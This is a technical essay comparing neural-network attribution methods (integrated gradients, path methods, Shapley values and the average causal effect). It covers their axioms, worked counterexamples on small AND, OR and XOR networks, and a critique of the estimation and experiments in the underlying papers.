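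That proviso can fail in very simple cases. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the line between these points, so integrated gradients is undefined, even though max(x1, x2) agrees with the OR network on all four binary inputs.

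A program approximates the integral by averaging gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness provides a check, because if the attributions do not add up to the output difference, the program needs more points. Completeness also allows attributions to be expressed as shares of the total. For one molecule that a network classified as active against a biological target, pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. In another chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which led the researchers to a design fault that made the network treat those atoms alike. This is a good sign that the attributions reflect the network's own behaviour, but a plain gradient might have revealed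 the same fault.

### Other paths and the sharing of costs

A straight line is one of many routes from x′ to x. Any route γ defines a path method:

attribution to xi = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi(γ(t)) · (dγi/dt) dt

The completeness proof works for all of these paths, but each input's share depends on the path. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with f = x1 · x2, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The attribution to x1 is the area under the path in the unit square, and the attribution to x2 is the area above it, so the two always sum to 1. The diagonal path gives each input 1/2. A path along the bottom edge and then up the right side gives 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, because x2 is still 0 while x1 changes, so the product stays at 0.

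Economists had studied these methods decades earlier as ways to share costs. In that setting, xi is the amount that participant i demands from a joint project, f(x) is the cost of meeting all the demands, and the attributions are the participants' bills. The baseline is zero demand, which costs nothing. Integrated gradients is the Aumann–Shapley method, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. In 2004 Eric Friedman proved that every way of sharing costs that meets completeness, linearity and dummy is a path method or a weighted average of path methods. His paths are monotone, meaning that no participant's demand decreases along the path from zero to its final amount.

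### The Shapley value

Shapley's own earlier solution, from 1953, concerns a team whose members join one at a time. Let v(S) be the value that a group S would produce on its own. The Shapley value of member i is the amount that i adds on joining, averaged over all n! orders in which n members can join:

φi = Σ over S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Shapley showed that for such team games, only this formula satisfies the axioms of completeness, dummy, symmetry and additivity (linearity for unweighted sums), as Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) recount in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*.

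Applying Shapley values to a neural network requires choosing a definition of v(S), and authors have chosen differently. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that because of this variety, the uniqueness result gives no meaningful reason to prefer any one version. The version closest to integrated gradients is their Baseline Shapley, where v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. Versions that average over the inputs outside S raise the separate problem of which distribution to use.

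With two inputs there are two orders. On the test networks, x1 adds the following:

| | x1 switched first: f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) | x1 switched last: f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| XOR | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The entries match those for integrated gradients because each order is a path that runs along the edges of the square instead of its diagonal. Baseline Shapley averages the attributions over all n! such paths. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for models without gradients, such as collections of decision trees. But it can require a lot of computation. A 100-by-100-pixel picture has 10,000! orders, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

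As with occlusion, the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. Hama and colleagues add that some mixtures of actual and baseline values are physically impossible, so the resulting output may be meaningless. Integrated gradients has this problem too, since it can set a yes-or-no input to an impossible value such as 0.4. The problem is less serious for photographs, because a uniformly darkened photograph is still a photograph.

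### A case where the two methods disagree

Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on f = min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), where the output goes from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients follows the straight line (t, 3t) from the baseline to the input. Along this line x1 is the smaller input, so the gradient is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, and x1 gets the whole difference of 1. The Shapley value switches the inputs from their baseline values one at a time and averages over both orders. The output stays at 0 until the second input switches, so each input gets 1 in one order and 0 in the other, which averages to 1/2. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

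Both answers match observable behavior of the function. At (1, 3), small changes to x1 change the output by the same amount, and small changes to x2 don't affect it. But setting either input to 0 makes the output 0.

The example also shows that integrated gradients can change abruptly when an input changes slightly. If x2 stays at 3 and x1 rises from 2.9 to 3.1, the attribution to x1 drops from 2.9 to 0, because x2 has become the smaller input along the line. The Shapley value of x1 only rises from 1.45 to 1.5. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that in networks with ReLU or max functions, there can be no fixed limit on how sensitive integrated gradients are to the input.

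Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer integrated gradients to the Shapley value, using the example f = x1¹⁰⁰ · x2 with baseline (0, 0) and both inputs at 2. The Shapley value gives each input half of the output, which they find naive. Integrated gradients gives x1 a share of 100/101, because x1 accounts for 100 of the 101 factors in the product. Their judgment is reasonable for small changes, since raising x1 by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while raising x2 by 1% multiplies it by only 1.01. But the equal split is reasonable when the comparison is with the baseline, because setting either input to 0 makes the output 0. The two methods agree when a function is linear in each input separately, as x1 · x2 is. For the product at (5, 1000) that Chattopadhyay and colleagues discuss, both give 2500 to each input.

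### What the axioms prove

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the axioms lead almost inevitably to integrated gradients. They claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They cited Friedman's theorem for the first claim and gave no new proof. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, also satisfy the axioms.

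Lundstrom and colleagues show that the theorem does not carry over from cost sharing to neural networks. In cost sharing, higher demand never lowers the cost, and no one is charged a negative amount. A neural network's output can fall as an input rises, as XOR's does, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, which admits methods that Friedman's setting excludes.

Their counterexample uses f = x1 · x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), where the output is 0 at both ends. The path goes from (0, 0) up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). On the way up, the output stays at 0 because x1 is 0. On the way across, the output rises to 1, so x1 gets 1. On the way down, it falls back to 0, so x2 gets −1. This method meets all four axioms, but no average of monotone paths could produce its attribution of (1, −1), since those paths all give (0, 0). The attribution is also absurd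 as an account of responsibility, because x2 has the same value in the input as in the baseline. An unchanged input can thus get a nonzero attribution, so completeness does not by itself imply sensitivity, although the 2017 paper had said it does. It does for monotone paths, where an unchanged input always gets 0.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the result by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as inputs move from their baseline values towards their actual values. They prove that any method satisfying this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy is an average of monotone path methods. The proof covers smooth functions and extends to ReLU networks if the paths do not run along the network's corners. Nobody has settled whether, without the extra axiom, every method that meets the original four is an average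 of path methods, monotone or not.

The claim about symmetry fails for a different reason. The symmetry axiom applies only when two inputs start equal and end equal. As Lerma and Lucas point out, a path can bend in all other cases. Under one such rule, as t goes from 0 to 1, each input covers a fraction t^(1 + |xi − xi′|) of the distance from its baseline to its actual value. Inputs that start equal and end equal stay equal along the path, so symmetry holds. From (0, 0) to (1, 3), the rule gives the curve (t², 3t⁴). For the function x1 · x2, this curve gives attributions of 1 and 2, whereas the straight line gives 1.5 and 1.5.

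Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) presents a method developed for practical use, which bends the path to reduce noise, and proves that it preserves symmetry. The method is not a clean counterexample to the 2017 theorem, though, because its path adapts to the network and the theorem concerns paths chosen independently of the function.

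Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restore uniqueness by adding affine scale invariance. This requires that attributions stay the same when an input is shifted or rescaled and the model is adjusted to match, as when a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Every path must then be a stretched copy of a single path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1). Symmetry requires that path to be the diagonal, so integrated gradients is the only monotone path method left. The power rule above violates affine scale invariance because its exponents depend on the units.

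This result compares only single paths, while the Shapley value averages over many. Excluding the Shapley value therefore requires an axiom on which it differs from integrated gradients. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists dummy, linearity, affine scale invariance and symmetry as axioms that both methods meet. It also lists demand monotonicity for Baseline Shapley and proportionality for integrated gradients.

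Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls as an input rises, the input's attribution never falls either. The drop from 2.9 to 0 in the minimum example violates it. Proportionality requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the input values. The function inside the AND network, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), depends only on the sum. At (1, 2), integrated gradients divides its output of 2 into 2/3 and 4/3, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley value divides it into 1/2 and 3/2.

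Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients is the only attribution method, not just the only path method, that satisfies proportionality, linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. They derive further characterisations from other axioms, including one that fixes how to divide products of powers such as x1¹⁰⁰ · x2. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on proportionality, which makes sense for investors who put money into a common fund. They concede that it seems less natural for the inputs of a network, and they doubt that a single best method exists.

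### What a share means causally

The disagreements have a common source, which becomes visible when one splits the output difference into the effects of separate interventions. For two inputs that go from 0 to 1,

f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = (effect of x1 alone) + (effect of x2 alone) + interaction

where "alone" means that the other input stays at 0, and the interaction is whatever remains.

| | Effect of x1 alone | Effect of x2 alone | Interaction |
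|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Experiments on the network determine all three columns, but no experiment determines how much of the interaction belongs to x1, because the interaction arises only when both inputs change. Completeness still requires dividing all of it between the inputs. The Shapley value splits it equally, while integrated gradients splits it according to how the function behaves between the corners of the square.

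The formula ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 2) shows how much can depend on that behaviour. Like ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), it computes AND on all four binary inputs. Along the diagonal it is active only for the last third, where its gradients are 2 and 1, so integrated gradients gives 2/3 to x1 and 1/3 to x2. This does not violate implementation invariance, because the two formulas differ at fractional inputs. But if the inputs are only ever 0 or 1, the unequal shares reflect outputs at inputs that never occur. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2 for both formulas.

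A share therefore need not equal the effect of any single intervention. In the AND network at (1, 1), removing either input lowers the output by 1. The shares must sum to the output difference of 1, so each input gets 1/2, which no change to a single binary input produces. In XOR, both shares are 0 because the total to be shared is 0, but changing either input always changes the output, so a share of 0 does not mean that an input has no influence.

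What the shares do equal is an average of effects. For integrated gradients, this follows from writing out the definition of the derivative:

IGi = (xi − xi′) · ∫₀¹ lim ε→0 [f(γ(t) with ε added to input i) − f(γ(t))] / ε dt

The difference in the square brackets is the individual causal effect of raising input i by ε at the point γ(t). Integrated gradients averages the effects of these infinitesimal interventions, per unit of change, along the line from baseline to input, and multiplies the average by input i's actual value minus its baseline value. For OR, the effect per unit is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2.

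So integrated gradients has a clear causal meaning, but most of its interventions are on input vectors other than the one the user asked about. The Shapley value likewise averages the effect of switching one input from its baseline to its actual value, over mixtures of baseline and actual values for the others. With two inputs, choosing the other's value by a fair coin flip gives the same average, but this no longer holds with three. In a three-way AND whose inputs switch from 0 to 1, each input's Shapley value is 1/3, because an input changes the output only when it switches last, which happens in a third of the possible orders. Independent fair coin flips set both other inputs to 1 only a quarter of the time, so they give an average of 1/4.

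Hama and colleagues describe choosing a definition as a problem of finding the causes of effects, whereas machine learning more often studies the effects of causes. An intervention changes an input and measures the result, while a sharing method works backwards from a result that many different changes could have prevented.

### How the baseline changes the answer

All these averages depend on where the line starts. The next table gives the attributions to x1 and x2 at (1, 1) for three fixed baselines. Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley agree on every entry. The last column gives the average attributions when all four binary inputs are equally likely baselines.

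| | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1) | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 3/8, 3/8 |
| OR | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/8, 1/8 |
| XOR | 0, 0 | −1/2, −1/2 | −1, 0 | −1/4, −1/4 |

In XOR, x1 either has no effect on the output or lowers it, depending on the baseline. Each entry is correct for its own baseline. With baseline (0, 1), for example, x2 has not changed, so it cannot account for any of the difference. The same arithmetic is a problem for images. The factor xi − xi′ is 0 wherever a pixel equals the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of 0. Lundstrom and colleagues mention the example of recognising a blackbird, where the network may rely on those black pixels.

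Common remedies are to average the results over a black and a white baseline, or over many training pictures used as baselines, so that no single colour counts as absent. Completeness then holds relative to the average output over the baselines, which is why the last column sums to 3/4, 1/4 and −1/2.

Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that contains no signal, because a low score is not enough. They give the example of a microscope picture altered slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions for an elephant photograph could contain traces of the alteration. A black picture and random noise both qualify as baselines. The researchers prefer black partly because it can produce cleaner heatmaps, though that reason is unrelated to what caused the output.

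## The average causal effect of an input neuron

Methods that divide an output difference among input neurons compare one actual input with one baseline input, so the shares depend on both. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead set one input neuron to a chosen value and average the output over the values of the others.

### The definition

For an input x that is always 0 or 1, the average causal effect (ACE) has a standard definition:

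E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

Many input neurons can hold any value in a range, so there is no obvious pair of values to compare. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore define a separate effect for each value α of an input xi:

ACE of xi at α = E[y | do(xi = α)] − baseline of xi

baseline of xi = average of E[y | do(xi = a)] over a, uniform from low to high

The first term is the interventional expectation, and low and high are the ends of the neuron's range. The definition uses a uniform distribution because it assumes the least about which value an outside agent would pick. Users who know more can substitute another distribution or a single reference value.

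The next table gives the average causal effect for the test networks, calculated by hand, with x2 as a fair coin flip and x1 uniform from 0 to 1 in the baseline.

| | Average output, x1 set to 1 | Average output, x1 set to 0 | Difference | ACE of x1 at 1, uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| OR | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| XOR | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The input x1 has the same average effect on AND and OR because changing it changes each output in half of the cases. For AND these are the cases where x2 = 1, and for OR the cases where x2 = 0, but the average does not show this difference. In XOR, changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output when x2 = 0 and lowers it when x2 = 1, so the changes cancel and the average effect is zero.

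The uniform baseline makes the attribution depend on the ends of the input's range. Suppose the output equals the input x, and x ranges from 0 to 10. The baseline is 5, so x = 8 has an ACE of +3. If one faulty record stretches the range to 100, the baseline becomes 50 and the same x = 8 has an ACE of −42, although the network has not changed.

### Gradients and the slope of the curve

A gradient, as an individual causal effect, belongs to one input vector and the ACE to a population, but a simple relation connects them. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, prove that the slope of the average effect at α equals the average gradient there:

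d/dα E[y | do(xi = α)] = E[∂f/∂xi at xi = α]

The baseline drops out because it is a constant. In the AND network, for x1 between 0 and 1, the gradient is 0 when x2 = 0 and 1 when x2 = 1. The average is 1/2, the slope of the line α/2, which runs from 0 to 1/2 in the table. In XOR the two gradients are 1 and −1, which average to 0, so the curve is flat at 1/2. Averaging the absolute gradients would give 1 and show that x1 affects the output, but the result would no longer be the slope of a causal effect.

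### The same curve under an older name

Statisticians had been drawing this curve since 2001, when Jerome Friedman proposed the partial dependence plot. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, write partial dependence as the average of a model's output with one input fixed and the others drawn from their ordinary joint distribution. In practice, one fixes the input at α in every training example and averages the n outputs:

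(1/n) · Σj f(α, the other inputs of example j)

Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the same procedure the naive way to compute the interventional expectation. So if the inputs do not cause one another, the ACE curve is the partial dependence curve shifted vertically so that its average over the range is zero.

In the paper's first experiment, Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a three-layer network to distinguish three species of iris by the length and width of their petals and sepals, and drew such a curve for each measurement and species. Small petals had a positive effect on the score for *Iris setosa*, medium ones on *versicolor* and large ones on *virginica*. They also trained a decision tree on the data, and it separated the species mainly by petal width. Petal width had a strongly positive ACE for each species in the range where the tree predicted that species.

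The agreement suggests that the network learned a sensible rule. It is weaker evidence that the curves measure the network's behaviour accurately, because the tree learned from the flower data, not from the network. The experiment also doesn't support the claim that no other attribution method offers such a global view, since a partial dependence plot also offers one.

Zhao and Hastie point out that the formula for partial dependence is identical to Pearl's back-door adjustment, which recovers causal effects in the world from observed data. For a partial dependence plot to show an input's causal effect on the real outcome, the model must predict that outcome well. None of the other inputs may be an effect of the input under study, and together they must block every path by which a common cause could link that input to the outcome. Measuring an input's effect on the network's own output does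 not require ruling out hidden common causes.

Zhao and Hastie recall a case in which an input's effect on a model's output differed from its effect in the world. A model of deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the better care lowered their risk. Setting "asthma" to 1 in such a model lowers the predicted risk, so the average effect on the output is correctly negative. A doctor who mistook this for the effect of asthma on patients might send them home.

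Zhao and Hastie used data on 506 areas around Boston to plot the house prices predicted by three kinds of model against air pollution. Predicted prices hardly changed until pollution reached a high level, then dropped. Zhao and Hastie were willing to assume that pollution does not cause the other recorded variables, such as crime or distance from the centre, but they left open whether the drop was causal or came from an unrecorded variable.

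Goldstein and colleagues proposed a more detailed plot in 2015 that draws one curve for each example instead of averaging. For XOR, it would show one line rising from 0 to 1 and another falling from 1 to 0, where the ACE shows only a flat line.

### Estimating the average from a single point

Chattopadhyay and colleagues reject the direct average because it takes n runs of the network for every value of α and because they expect its variance to be high when there are many inputs. The second reason is doubtful. The error of a sample average depends on how much the output varies and on the number of samples, not directly on the number of inputs. If the output lies between 0 and 1, the standard error from 10,000 independent examples is at most 0.005.

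Their alternative needs only the means and covariances of the inputs, which Proposition 2 justifies taking from the ordinary data. As in the earlier case of a hidden common cause, setting xi to α makes it independent of the other inputs and leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The mean of xi becomes α, and its variance and its covariances with the other inputs become 0. The proof also covers outputs that the inputs share, which make the inputs dependent only if someone selects examples by those outputs.

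The next step approximates the network near the mean input μ by a second-order Taylor expansion:

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + ∇f(μ) · (x − μ) + ½ (x − μ)ᵀ H (x − μ)

H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of f at μ. Averaging over the inputs removes the middle term, because x − μ is zero on average. What remains is

E[y | do(xi = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σj Σk Hjk · Cov(xj, xk)

The estimate is exact for f = x1 · x2². If x2 has mean m and variance v, the first term is αm² and the second is αv, which add up to α times the average of x2². For other functions, its accuracy depends on how close the network is to quadratic over the whole spread of the data.

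A network with k inputs has k² second derivatives, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid computing H. They split the covariance matrix into its eigenvectors, the directions along which the data vary independently of one another in the sense of having no covariance. They scale each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue to get a vector v, and measure the curvature of f along it with a very small step ε:

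vᵀHv ≈ [f(μ + εv) + f(μ − εv) − 2f(μ)] / ε²

The sum of these curvatures equals the double sum above. On a network with four hidden layers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one computation took 0.04 seconds this way and 3.04 seconds with the exact Hessian, and the two results agreed almost perfectly. This validates the shortcut for the second-order term, but not the Taylor estimate itself, which would have to be compared with the true average.

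The method also saves less computation over the direct average than it appears to. Chattopadhyay and colleagues count three forward passes, but the passes at μ + εv and μ − εv each include one input vector per direction. MNIST pictures have 784 pixels, so the method can need up to 1,569 evaluations of the network. Averaging the output over 1,569 real pictures would take the same number of evaluations, and the standard error would be at most about 0.013 for an output between 0 and 1.

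The final step is to repeat the estimate at evenly spaced values of α and fit a polynomial, called a causal regressor. Bayesian model selection determines its degree. The polynomial gives the interventional expectation at any other α without further runs, and integrating it gives the baseline. The regression also gives an uncertainty estimate, and the paper recommends computing more points where the uncertainty is large.

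### What happens at the corners of a ReLU

The derivation assumes that the network's activation functions are smooth, but the iris network used ReLUs. A network built only from ReLUs and weighted sums computes a piecewise linear function, made of flat pieces joined at corners. Within each piece every second derivative is 0, so the estimate reduces to f(μ), the output for the average input. A softmax or another smooth function at the end adds some curvature, but the estimate still doesn't account for the bends in the ReLU layers.

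A hand calculation, not a published finding, shows the size of the error. Suppose f = ReLU(x1 + x2), where x2 is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x1 is set to −0.5. The output is 0.5 when x2 is +1 and 0 when x2 is −1, so the true average is 0.25. Replacing x2 with its mean, 0, gives an estimate of ReLU(−0.5) = 0.

In the test networks, the estimate happens to be right when x1 is 0 or 1, but it is wrong for the values in between, which the baseline also averages over. For AND, the true curve is α/2, but the estimated one is ReLU(α − 1/2), whose average from 0 to 1 is 1/8 instead of 1/4. The estimated ACE at x1 = 1 is then as follows.

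| | True ACE | Taylor estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| OR | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| XOR | 0 | −1/4 |

The estimate gives different effects for AND and OR, whose average effects are equal, and a nonzero effect for XOR, whose average effect is zero. At α = 1/2, exactly on the corner, the shortcut for the Hessian fails. With the step of 10⁻⁶ that Chattopadhyay and colleagues use, it gives 250,000 for AND instead of the correct 1/4. This rarely happens in a real network, but it can happen when a program tries evenly spaced values on a simple one. All these errors come from the estimator, not the definition, and averaging over real examples removes them.

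Chattopadhyay and colleagues did average directly in one experiment. They trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST's images of handwritten digits. This kind of network learns to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them from those numbers. They kept only the decoder, the half that reconstructs the images. It had ten binary inputs, one for each digit, and ten continuous inputs for variations in style, and its outputs were pixels. Because the model specifies the distribution of its inputs, they could sample inputs from it and average over the samples.

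Turning on the switch for a digit had a positive effect on the pixels where that digit appears. With the switch for 8 on, moving one continuous input from −3 to 3 rotated the digit, moving another changed its size, and moving the others had no visible effect. The pictures drawn under the same interventions showed the same changes. This is the paper's most convincing demonstration of the definition, because anyone can see what the interventions do. It is not evidence for the Taylor estimate, which it did not use.

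### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. Unrolled in time, it is a large feedforward network, so the method above still applies if all the inputs are given in advance. The method fails when each output becomes the next input, because changing an early input then changes the later inputs and their means and covariances.

For this case, Chattopadhyay and colleagues set the chosen input to α in every training sequence, run the network forward to generate the later inputs, and compute new means and covariances from the results. They then apply the Taylor formula, which seems unnecessary. The network has already run on every sequence by then, and at most one more step per sequence would give the outputs. Averaging those outputs directly would avoid the Taylor approximation error.

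To limit the computation, they look back only τ steps, where τ is the average distance to the earliest input for which the output's derivative is nonzero. Their argument for this cut-off covers only inputs that determine the output one-to-one, so they claim only that the output depends "strongly" on the last τ steps.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the average causal effect (ACE) on synthetic sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. The first three numbers came from a normal distribution centered on 1 in one class and on −1 in the other. All later numbers varied around 0 and carried no information about the class. A small recurrent network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with a single hidden neuron, reached an accuracy of 98.94%. They then compared the ACE with integrated gradients, showing only positive attributions. They also replaced each of the first three numbers with noise around 0 in a million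 test sequences.

| | ACE | Integrated gradients | Predictions changed by noise, of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1,956 |
| Second number | 0.72 | 0.28 | 9 |
| Third number | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

They conclude that the network never uses the third number, so the ACE of 0 is correct and integrated gradients is wrong. The table supports this only in part. By the same test, the first number matters far more than the second, and integrated gradients ranks them in that order while the ACE reverses it. The test is also crude, because it counts only changes of label and misses changes in the score that leave the label intact. And because the three numbers carry the same information, replacing one at a time has the same problem as in the OR network. Replacing even the first number changed only 0.2% of the predictions.

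They blame the 0.2 on biases from strong correlations between the inputs. But integrated gradients uses only the network, the input and the baseline, so correlations in the data cannot bias its calculation. It also satisfies the dummy axiom, so unless the 0.2 is a numerical error, the network's score must depend on the third number somewhere on the line between baseline and input.

The flight experiment used real recordings from NASA. A recurrent network, with its outputs fed back as inputs, learned to predict how a flight continues. The calculation of τ gave a look-back of about 20 seconds. In one flight, the runway was slippery and the pilot could not brake in time. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that the aircraft's sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown depended strongly on its sideways and forward acceleration, pitch and roll during the preceding seven seconds. They say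 this agrees with the report from the flight data recorder. The map for a normal flight had no particular structure, and integrated gradients did not separate the two flights as clearly.

Two flights are a small sample, and the recorder's report describes the aircraft rather than the network. Part of the contrast may also come from how ACE is defined. Each input's ACE is a fixed curve that depends only on that input's own value, so a flight with extreme readings will produce a vivid map wherever the curves are steep at their ends.

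### The dispute over f = ab

Chattopadhyay and colleagues put their main case against integrated gradients in the form of a product, f(a, b) = ab, with baseline (2, 2). They compare the inputs (3, 5) and (3, 100). Along the line from the baseline, the gradient for a is the current value of b, so the attribution to a is the distance it moves, 1, times the average of b on the way:

at (3, 5): 1 × (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5

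at (3, 100): 1 × (2 + 100)/2 = 51

The attributions to b are 7.5 and 245. The paper reports nearly the same numbers and calls them misleading because a gets very different attributions in the two cases, even though its value and baseline are the same in both.

Suppose a is uniform from 0 to 10 and b is independently uniform from 0 to 100. Setting a to 3 gives an average output of 3 × 50 = 150. The average over all values of a is 5 × 50 = 250. The ACE of a = 3 is therefore −100, whether b is 5 or 100.

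But the effect of a depends on b, as with the product at (5, 1000). Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b is 5, and 100 when b is 100. The −100 is an average of effects that also vary with b. Compared with a = 5, the value a = 3 lowers the output by 10 when b is 5 and by 200 when b is 100. For the case (3, 5), −100 is therefore ten times the actual effect, even for the comparison that the ACE makes.

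Chattopadhyay and colleagues add that "the entire change in y" comes from b. This is true of the change from (3, 5) to (3, 100), but their example uses (2, 2) as the baseline, so a also changes, from 2 to 3. With (3, 5) as the baseline and (3, 100) as the input, integrated gradients attributes 0 to a and 285 to b, which is the answer they want.

The ACE also does not remove the influence of b. If b ranged from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, the ACE of a = 3 would be −10 instead of −100. The ACE uses the average of b in a population instead of its value in one case, so it measures something different from integrated gradients.

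*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reaches a compatible view by different reasoning. It says that integrated gradients has "an unambiguous causal interpretation" and mentions the ACE as an alternative that some authors prefer. Individual and average effects are easy to confuse. The paper's main text describes the 2019 method as computing an individual causal effect, but its appendix describes it as computing an average one.

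### Which axioms the average effect satisfies

Chattopadhyay and colleagues claim that the ACE satisfies every axiom they list except completeness. Implementation invariance holds because the definition uses only the function the network computes. The dummy axiom also holds, because if an input never affects the output, its curve is flat and equals its baseline.

"Neural Network Attributions: A Causal Perspective" also claims that the ACE has input invariance, meaning that its attributions don't change when a constant is added to every input in the data and the network is adjusted to compensate. Kindermans and colleagues showed in 2017 that this shift changes the attributions of almost all methods. The ACE stays the same because the range of each input shifts with the data. Integrated gradients also stays the same if its baseline shifts with the data, so the problem is keeping a fixed baseline,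 such as all zeros.

The claim about sensitivity is wrong under Sundararajan and colleagues' definition of that axiom. In the XOR network, the input (1, 0) differs from the baseline (0, 0) only in x1, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Sensitivity therefore requires a nonzero attribution for x1, but its ACE is 0. This example and the next two are hand calculations, not published findings.

The ACE can also be 0 without cancellation between cases. Suppose the output equals x, with x uniform from 0 to 1. At x = 0.5 the ACE is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, although the output differs from its value at x = 0 and only x could have caused the difference. A continuous curve must equal its own average somewhere, so every input has at least one value at which its ACE is 0. The axiom compares two input vectors and the ACE has no baseline vector, so one could argue that the axiom does not apply to the ACE. That would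 still not show that the ACE satisfies it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue only that the ACE takes a reference value into account.

The ACE also violates symmetry if the inputs have different distributions. The product ab is symmetric in a and b, but at (3, 3), with the ranges used above, the ACE is −100 for a and 3 × 5 − 250 = −235 for b. The difference comes from the data. This is reasonable for an average over a population, but the ACE therefore satisfies symmetry only when swapping the two inputs leaves their joint distribution and ranges unchanged.

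### Training networks with the average effect

Later researchers have used the ACE to change networks as well as to explain them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive ACE*, wanted image classifiers to work on kinds of pictures absent from their training data, such as sketches after training on photographs. Their network first turns a picture into a list of features and then classifies the features. They compute the ACE of each feature on the label and collect the results in a vector c. During training, they compare each picture with a random picture of the same class and one of another class, and add the penalty

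max{distance(c, c same class) − distance(c, c other class) + 0.05, 0}

The penalty is 0 once the vector is closer to that of the same class by a margin of 0.05. The idea is that the mechanism from features to label should be stable across picture styles.

The gains over ordinary training were small. Average accuracy rose from 98.1% to 98.5% on rotated digits, from 77.8% to 78.1% on photographs from four collections, and from 87.2% to 87.3% on a mixture of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment twice and chose their models with validation data from the test domain, so differences of 0.1 or 0.3 points are hard to distinguish from chance.

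It is also unclear how much the causal average contributes. The classifier is linear, so the ACE of a feature with weight w and value z on the class score is w × (z − the midpoint of its range). For two pictures of the same class, the midpoints cancel, and the distance between their ACE vectors is a weighted distance between their features. The penalty then makes the features more similar, much as earlier methods do, unless converting scores to probabilities makes an important difference.

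Kancheti and colleagues use average effects to build in what experts already know. If the training data contain only active people who eat a lot and stay slim, a network may learn that eating more lowers body weight. An expert knows the direction of the true effect, if not its size. The expert therefore supplies a shape, such as rising, U-shaped or zero, and the program finds the function of that shape that gives the best validation accuracy. Because the slope of the average effect is the average gradient, training can then push the gradients towards the slope of that function. For each training example, the penalty is

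max{0, |network's gradient − required slope| − tolerance}

with the absolute differences added up over all the inputs that have a prior. This demands more than matching the average. In XOR the ACE of x1 is already flat, but the gradients of 1 at (0, 0) and −1 at (1, 1) would each incur a penalty when the required slope is 0. That matters for fairness, because a network could otherwise use race to raise some people's scores and lower others' while its average effect stayed at zero.

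On COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, Kancheti and colleagues required race to have no direct effect, meaning no effect when the other inputs are held fixed. The typical distance of the ACE curve from zero fell from 0.055 to 0.016 for the input "African American", and accuracy fell from 67.9% to 67.1%. On the Boston housing data, they required prices to be lower with more crime or high pollution and higher with more rooms, and accuracy fell from 88.2% to 85.3%. These are real losses of accuracy, although they write in their summary that the method does not compromise it.

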